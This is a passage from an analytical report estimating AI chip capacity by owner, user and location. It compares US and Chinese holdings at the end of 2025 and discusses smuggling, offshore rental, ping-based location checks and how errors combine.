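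The researchers fill this gap with analysts' estimates and the companies' reported capital spending. For most of 2025, they assign about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. These companies pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do, so they get 3 to 6% more chips than their share of revenue would suggest.

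Google has the largest part of the five companies' 71% share of world capacity. At the end of 2025 it had around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of them came from TPUs. Chinese companies held just over 5% of world capacity, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI lists smuggled chips as a separate category. Adding the median estimate would raise China's share to nearly 9%, and adding the highest would raise it to about 13%. The world total wouldn't change, because Nvidia's sales already include these chips, so an analyst who adds them to China's total must subtract them from another owner's.

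Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the five large companies, CoreWeave or xAI. Most seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, which are grouped with other owners that together hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total capacity. Correcting for smuggling therefore reduces the share of these smaller owners but does not change the large American companies' 71% share.

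### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the capacity that five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
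| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | – |

The five used about 31% of the capacity that vendors had sold by then. OpenAI used almost as much as the roughly 2 million H100e in all of China, including smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e. They rented nearly all of it, so most of their capacity appears in the ownership data under Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Adding the capacity companies use to the capacity they own would count those chips twice.

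The two sets of estimates also show how much of a large company's capacity goes to its AI lab. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but DeepMind used about a third of that. The rest ran Google's other products or served cloud customers. The interval for DeepMind is wide because outsiders must guess how Google divides its chips, whereas OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts.

There is no matching estimate for Chinese developers. The user figures also don't include the chips' locations, so they can't show how much of this computing takes place in the United States.

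### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Only data would have crossed China's border, so the computing could not have appeared in customs records.

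Chinese companies can also rent chips from American companies. Epoch AI names ByteDance as one of Oracle's cloud customers. Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The table shows how a chip, its owner and its user can be in different countries.

| Chips | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips catalogued at Megaspeed's sites | Malaysia | Singaporean company | Chinese companies, among others |
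| Stored H200s | Hong Kong | Not reported | Nobody yet |
| Chinese-built data centre in the United States | United States | Chinese company | Chinese company |
| American cloud company's site abroad | Host country | American company | Any customer, including Chinese ones |

A chip's owner can also be unclear. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If so, the 86,000 chips catalogued at its sites would be Chinese by ownership and use, but Malaysian by location. These chips are equivalent to 86,000 H100e if they are all H100s, or about 190,000 if they have the same mix of models as the missing chips. Legal imports and domestic production give Chinese developers 1.2 million H100e, so including this one company's chips would raise the count by 7 to 16%.

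No public estimate gives the total computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives an indirect idea of its importance by comparing the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese companies. In its strict scenario, the US government stops remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the American lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. With the American total unchanged, Chinese companies lose half of their computing.

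The scenario doesn't separate rented chips from smuggled chips or H200s, so rented chips could be a large or small part of that half. The ratio also counts chips by location for the United States and by use for China, so a chip in Texas that ByteDance rents would be counted for both countries.

The US rule of November 2026 on remote access may already have begun to reduce rental. Crawford cites a Reuters report that the new limits could delay some Chinese models, which suggests that their developers depended on foreign data centres. The US government also added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies that month, according to Rhodium Group. Estimates made before November could therefore overstate rented capacity in 2027.

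The computing that Chinese developers use is different from the computing that runs Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. They run it on American chips for customers around the world. DeepSeek gains users this way, but it can't use those chips to train its next model, so they shouldn't count as Chinese capacity.

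### What location checks could add

Analysts would have to guess less if they could verify where chips are. CSET's researchers examined inspections in person, by post and by video, along with inventory software and several ways of locating chips remotely. They told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met their requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

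In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways:

greatest possible distance in km = reply time in milliseconds × 100

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 km of that server. This rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, but the chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Counting chips by country would require servers in more places to distinguish between these. A slow response is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays.

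The CSET team simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions to compare the costs of physical inspections and ping-based checks. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar in these simulations. CSET therefore favours a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

Inspecting randomly chosen chips could give a more precise estimate of smuggling than indictments and market reports do. Suppose 466,000 of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025, or 2.3%, were in China illegally. Inspectors who checked 1,000 chips at random would expect to find 23 missing, which would give a 90% interval of about 310,000 to 620,000 smuggled chips. The interval from indictments and market reports is 211,000 to 1.1 million. Checking 1,000 chips at a few sites would be much less informative, because chips from one site tend to go missing together.

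Such a survey would need inspectors at hundreds of sites. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security are extremely constrained. A missing chip might also be broken, in storage or in a country other than China.

Either method would work better with a list of the chips that should be there. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests combining location checks with a central registry. An analyst could then subtract the chips that passed a check from those in the registry, much as Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with the chips Nvidia catalogued. CNAS also proposed that companies notify the government when they re-export controlled chips or transfer them to a new owner, which would improve counts by ownership.

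Location verification is not yet a legal requirement for all exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the chips' location, but Tavenner still described it as a proposed law at the end of October 2026. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that could be ready within about a year. Even then, chips already in China could stay offline and never answer a ping, and rented chips would pass every location check because they are where their owners said they would be.

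## Combining the estimates into a national comparison

Epoch AI has published estimates of about 15%, 10% and 5% for China's share of the world's AI computing capacity. They differ mainly because they count different chips at different dates. Once the dates and definitions are matched, the evidence suggests that the United States had about seven times as much AI chip capacity as China at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 9.5 times.

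### Why China's share is 15%, 10% and 5%

The 15% comes from Epoch AI's list of clusters, the 5% from its ownership data, and the 10% from customs records. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the 10% as computing that has "landed" in China since 2022.

| | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2025 | 2022 to about mid-2026 | End of 2025 |
| Coverage | Publicly known clusters, 10–20% of world capacity | Imports and domestic production | Official sales by the main vendors |
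| Unit | 16-bit speed | H100e | H100e |
| Counted by | Location | Location | Owner |
| Smuggled chips | Unclear | Probably included | Excluded |

Smuggled chips explain most of the gap between 5% and 10%. The quarterly sales estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* make it possible to rebuild the lower figure and then add what it leaves out:

| Chips counted, end of 2025 | China (H100e) | Share of world |
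|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips made for China, and Huawei's chips | 1.09 million | 5.4% |
| With smuggled chips | 1.75 million | 8.7% |
| With other Chinese designers' chips | 1.92 million | 9.5% |

Counting by owner instead of location matters little here, because Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China.

The gap between 10% and 15% is harder to explain, and the number format probably doesn't account for most of it. Using the cluster list's own H100e totals would lower China's share to about 10%, but the match is a coincidence, since most of that drop probably comes from Chinese clusters with no known 8-bit speed.

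The date doesn't explain much either. China's share of official sales fell from 6.9% at the end of March 2025 to 5.4% at the end of the year. Even counting smuggled chips and those from the smaller Chinese designers, its share in March was only about 10%, not 15%.

The list covers a larger share of AI chip capacity in China than in the rest of the world. In March 2025 it contained the equivalent of 192,000 H100s in China, about 19% of the roughly 1 million H100e there, compared with about 12% of capacity elsewhere. Both figures are within the 10 to 20% that Pilz and colleagues estimated for the whole list, but if China's true share of world capacity were 10%, this difference would make it appear to be 15%.

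### From chips sold to chips at work

Chips take time to get from a vendor to a working data centre. Vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server maker. The server maker still has to build and ship the server, and installation can take weeks or months more. Chips that vendors have made but not sold are missing from the figures.

The same delay affects countries differently if one country's stock is growing faster. Vendors sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 22% of all the capacity sold up to then. China gained roughly 285,000 H100e that quarter, including smuggled chips, which was 15% of its total. A three-month delay therefore removes a larger share of the world's stock than of China's.

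Some chips also sit uninstalled until buildings and power are ready. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip production had become a binding constraint by May 2026. If so, a large stockpile of chips without power is unlikely in the United States, because buyers would have strong reason to install scarce chips quickly, though individual sites can still be late.

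Retirement matters less than one might expect. If sales grow at a steady rate, the share of all past sales that is older than a given age is:

share older than L years = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^L

| Yearly growth | Lost with a four-year life | Lost with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.37-fold | 28% | 15% |

The top two rows use Epoch AI's estimates of recent world growth. The last row uses the rate China would need to reach its official target for 2030. If growth stayed that slow for several years, analysts would need to know how long chips last, which they can mostly ignore today.

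Epoch AI makes no deduction for depreciation and calls its effect negligible. Sales data support this, since chips sold in 2022 come to about 283,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.4% of the total at the end of 2025. Even if chips lasted only two years, the comparison between countries would barely change, because chips sold before 2024 made up about 8% of both the world's total and China's.

Some chips fail before they are old. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 offers a rough ceiling for the failure rate, because a broken chip normally stops such a run. If each of its 419 stoppages in 54 days had destroyed one of its 16,000 chips, 18% would have failed in a year, but many stoppages have other causes and technicians can repair some faults. With a constant failure rate, the surviving share is:

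surviving share = ln(yearly growth factor) ÷ (ln(yearly growth factor) + yearly failure rate)

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the average unit is 13 months old, so an annual failure rate of 5% leaves 95% of the stock working and a rate of 18% leaves 84%. Failures change the ratio of two countries' working capacity only if their failure rates differ.

Part of China's idle capacity consists of empty buildings. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, but say developers are building and filling AI data centres at remarkable speed. Empty halls contain no chips, so analysts should adjust for them when estimating capacity from floor space or power, but not when estimating it from chip sales. Epoch AI's 76% occupancy rate for Horinger therefore shouldn't be applied to chips counted from sales.

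### Lining up the dates

A country's share of AI chip capacity is its capacity divided by the total, and both figures must be for the same date. Epoch AI estimated that capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, a share that mixes figures a year apart is wrong by more than a factor of three, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1 given the uncertainty in the growth rate. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of nine months, the error would still be a factor of 2.5.

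China's official total for September 2026, equivalent to 2.62 million H100s, shows how easily this happens:

| Date of the world total | World (H100e) | China's apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15.5 million | 17% |
| December 2025 | 20 million | 13% |
| September 2026 | About 41 million | 6% |

Only the last row uses matching dates, but it still compares working chips in China with chips sold worldwide. Allowing three months for installation lowers the world total to about 33 million and raises China's share to 8%.

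An analyst can move a figure to another date with this formula:

new figure = old figure × 2^(months between the dates ÷ doubling time in months)

Extrapolating capacity with a doubling time works best over a few months, and each country needs its own doubling time. China's supply can also change suddenly, as it did when the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

Mixing finished and unfinished sites causes a similar error. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large data centres, running or under construction in July 2026, account for about 12 million H100e and 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of 44 million, a third more than the 33 million suggested by sales. The gap may arise because the 12 million includes unfinished buildings that the 27% excludes. China had three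 of the 60 largest sites, or 5%, but this is a poor measure of its share of capacity, since sites differ in size and the list omits smaller ones.

### The United States and China at the end of 2025

The following estimate counts chips by location, in millions of H100e, and includes every chip sold by 31 December 2025.

| | Central | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
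| Chips from Chinese designers | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.29 | 1.60 |
| China | 1.93 | 1.51 | 2.90 |
| United States | 13.6 | 11.3 | 16.1 |

**Legal imports.** The A800 accounts for 38,000 H100e, the H800 for 116,000 and the H20 for 224,000. The low and high figures are the sums of the low and high ends of Epoch AI's quarterly ranges, as if all its errors went in the same direction. The total is slightly too low because it leaves out AMD's chips and the A100s that Chinese companies bought before US controls began in October 2022.

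Epoch AI's figures for Huawei add up to 708,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025. Dividing by Huawei's assumed 80% share of Chinese output gives 885,000 H100e for all Chinese designers. The range reflects Epoch AI's uncertainty about Huawei's total and a Huawei share between 75% and 85%.

**Smuggled chips.** The figures are Epoch AI's median and 90% interval.

**United States.** The customs records imply that the United States had about 68% of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025, or 13.6 million of 20 million H100e. The range allows for a US share between 62% and 75% and an error of 15% in the world total, which is about the size of Epoch AI's error on Blackwell chips.

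The American figure does not add domestic assembly to imports. An American factory that builds servers from Taiwanese boards uses chips that customs has already recorded, so adding its output would count them twice.

The value of American imports offers a partial check. Between January and July 2025, imports of computer hardware were $82 billion above their 2022 level. That would buy 2.1 million H100e in H100 servers or 4.0 million in B200 servers. Vendors sold about 7 million H100e worldwide in those months, so a 68% American share would be 4.8 million. The imports could account for that many if $7 billion to $9 billion of them were Google's TPU servers, which provide far more computing power per dollar. Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in the whole of 2025, so this is plausible if most of those TPUs went to the United States.

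#### Combining the errors

Adding up all the low figures would give China 1.29 million H100e, and adding up all the high ones would give 3.18 million. Both are unlikely, because separate errors partly cancel. A simple way to allow for this is to square each error, add the squares and take the square root. For China's upper limit, the errors are the distances from the central figures to the high ones:

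√(0.10² + 0.21² + 0.94²) = 0.97

China's upper limit is therefore 1.93 + 0.97 = 2.90 million. The same calculation with the low figures gives 0.42, so the lower limit is 1.93 − 0.42 = 1.51 million. Smuggling is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Removing all uncertainty about the other two rows would lower the upper limit by only 0.03 million.

Ratios need one more step, because their errors multiply. The American lead is 13.6 ÷ 1.93, or about 7.0. It would be smallest if China's total were 1.50 times the central figure and the American total were lower by a factor of 1.20. Taking logarithms turns these factors into distances that combine in the same way:

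√((ln 1.50)² + (ln 1.20)²) = 0.44, and e^0.44 ≈ 1.56

Dividing 7.0 by 1.56 gives a lower limit of 4.5. The corresponding calculation in the other direction gives an upper limit of about 9.5.

This method assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is only partly true. For example, if Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales are too low, both countries' totals are probably too low, and correcting the error would change the ratio less than either total. Epoch AI gives the same warning about comparing its intervals for different owners. If all the errors shifted the ratio in the same direction, the lead could be as small as 3.3 to 1 or as large as 13 to 1.

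Allowing for a three-month delay, these totals give a rough working stock of 10.5 million H100e in the United States and 1.6 million in China, a US lead of 6.4 to 1. The Chinese figure agrees with the official total for December 2025, equivalent to 1.61 million H100s. Officials count clusters rather than chip sales, so their total is a better check than another estimate based on vendors' accounts. The match could still be partly accidental, since officials don't publish what the total includes.

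### Which choices matter most

Several of the choices behind the 7-to-1 figure concern definitions rather than measurement. The table shows how much the figure changes when each of these choices is varied separately, ranked by the size of the change.

| Choice | Alternative | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | High estimate, low estimate or none | 4.7, 8.7 or 10.7 |
| Type of performance | Memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic | 3.7 |
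| Offshore use | Add 0.3 to 1.0 million H100e to China | 4.6–6.1 |
| Number format | Each chip's fastest mode, including 4-bit | About 9.7 |
| Utilisation | Chinese designers' chips 10–40% less effective | 7.4–8.7 |
| Installation | Three-month delay | 6.4 |
| Number format | 16-bit instead of 8-bit | About 7 |

Measuring memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic nearly halves the American lead, to 3.7 to 1, mainly because of Nvidia's H20. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e in arithmetic but can read data from memory as fast as 1.8 million H100s. China's total rises to about 3.7 million on this measure. The American total would change much less, since Nvidia's Blackwells and Google's TPU v7 have roughly the same advantage over an H100 in bandwidth as in arithmetic. The 3.7 to 1 ratio may be more realistic for generating text, where bandwidth is often the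 limit, but it is too favourable to China for training.

The offshore row is the least certain. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese internet companies' leases of data centres abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW in 2026. That figure excludes the "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs they rent from Western cloud companies. The low case counts only 300,000 rented H100s. The high case adds about 680,000 H100s, enough to fill 1 GW of the leased space, and assumes that the other gigawatt holds ordinary servers. Both cases use figures for 2026, so they probably overstate offshore capacity at the end of 2025. A full count by use would also have to adjust the American total, because American companies use chips abroad and foreign developers rent chips in the United States.

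The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed hardly matters when the data are complete, since almost every chip in the stock is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Including 4-bit speed would change the comparison more, because about 8.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were Blackwells, which are two or three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. If the United States had 68% of those Blackwells, its total would rise to about 22 million, while smuggled Blackwells would raise China's total to only 2.3 million.

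Utilisation has a modest effect on the national total because it applies to less than half of China's capacity.

Different combinations of counting choices give very different estimates of the American lead, even for the same chips on the same date. Measuring bandwidth and using the high offshore figure gives a lead of about 3 to 1. Measuring each chip's fastest mode, leaving out smuggled chips and discounting Chinese designs by 40% gives about 24 to 1.

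### Why agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks

Many of the published estimates share inputs. Epoch AI's component estimates and its ownership data both start from its own sales figures. If those figures are wrong, the estimates that use them will be wrong in the same direction and still agree with one another.

The smuggling estimates are also linked because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI also thanks the people who produced the two earlier estimates for feedback on its own. This is good research practice, but it makes the similarity of the three results less surprising. Outside analysts' work is another shared input, and Epoch AI says it can use only what research firms release publicly.

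A formula shows how much shared inputs matter. If several estimates have errors of the same size, the error of their average is:

error of the average = error of one estimate × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

Averaging several estimates reduces uncertainty less when their errors are correlated. If five estimates are each uncertain by 30% and their errors are unrelated, their average is uncertain by 13%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, on a scale from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, the average is still uncertain by 27%. Nobody has measured the correlation between these errors for estimates of AI capacity, but the methods used suggest that it is often high.

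Evidence from a different kind of record is more useful. Examples are Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records, satellite images of cooling equipment, and China's official total, despite its secrecy.

### What to ask of a national figure

A figure for a country's AI capacity is hard to interpret without these facts:

- **The date.** If the figure is a share, the world total needs the same date.
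- **The status of the chips.** They may be licensed, sold, delivered or working. The US records of 879,000 chips licensed for China carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).
- **The link to the country.** Both sides of a comparison should count chips in the same way, whether by location, ownership or use.
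- **The unit.** An H100e total should give the number format and say whether it uses dense speeds. A comparison of inference capacity should also give memory bandwidth.
- **The hard cases.** For China, these are smuggled chips, chips from designers other than Huawei, chips stored in Hong Kong and computing rented abroad.
- **The range.** It should come with a list of the errors it covers.
- **The original source of the chip counts.** Two figures that both start from Epoch AI's sales data count as one piece of evidence about sales.
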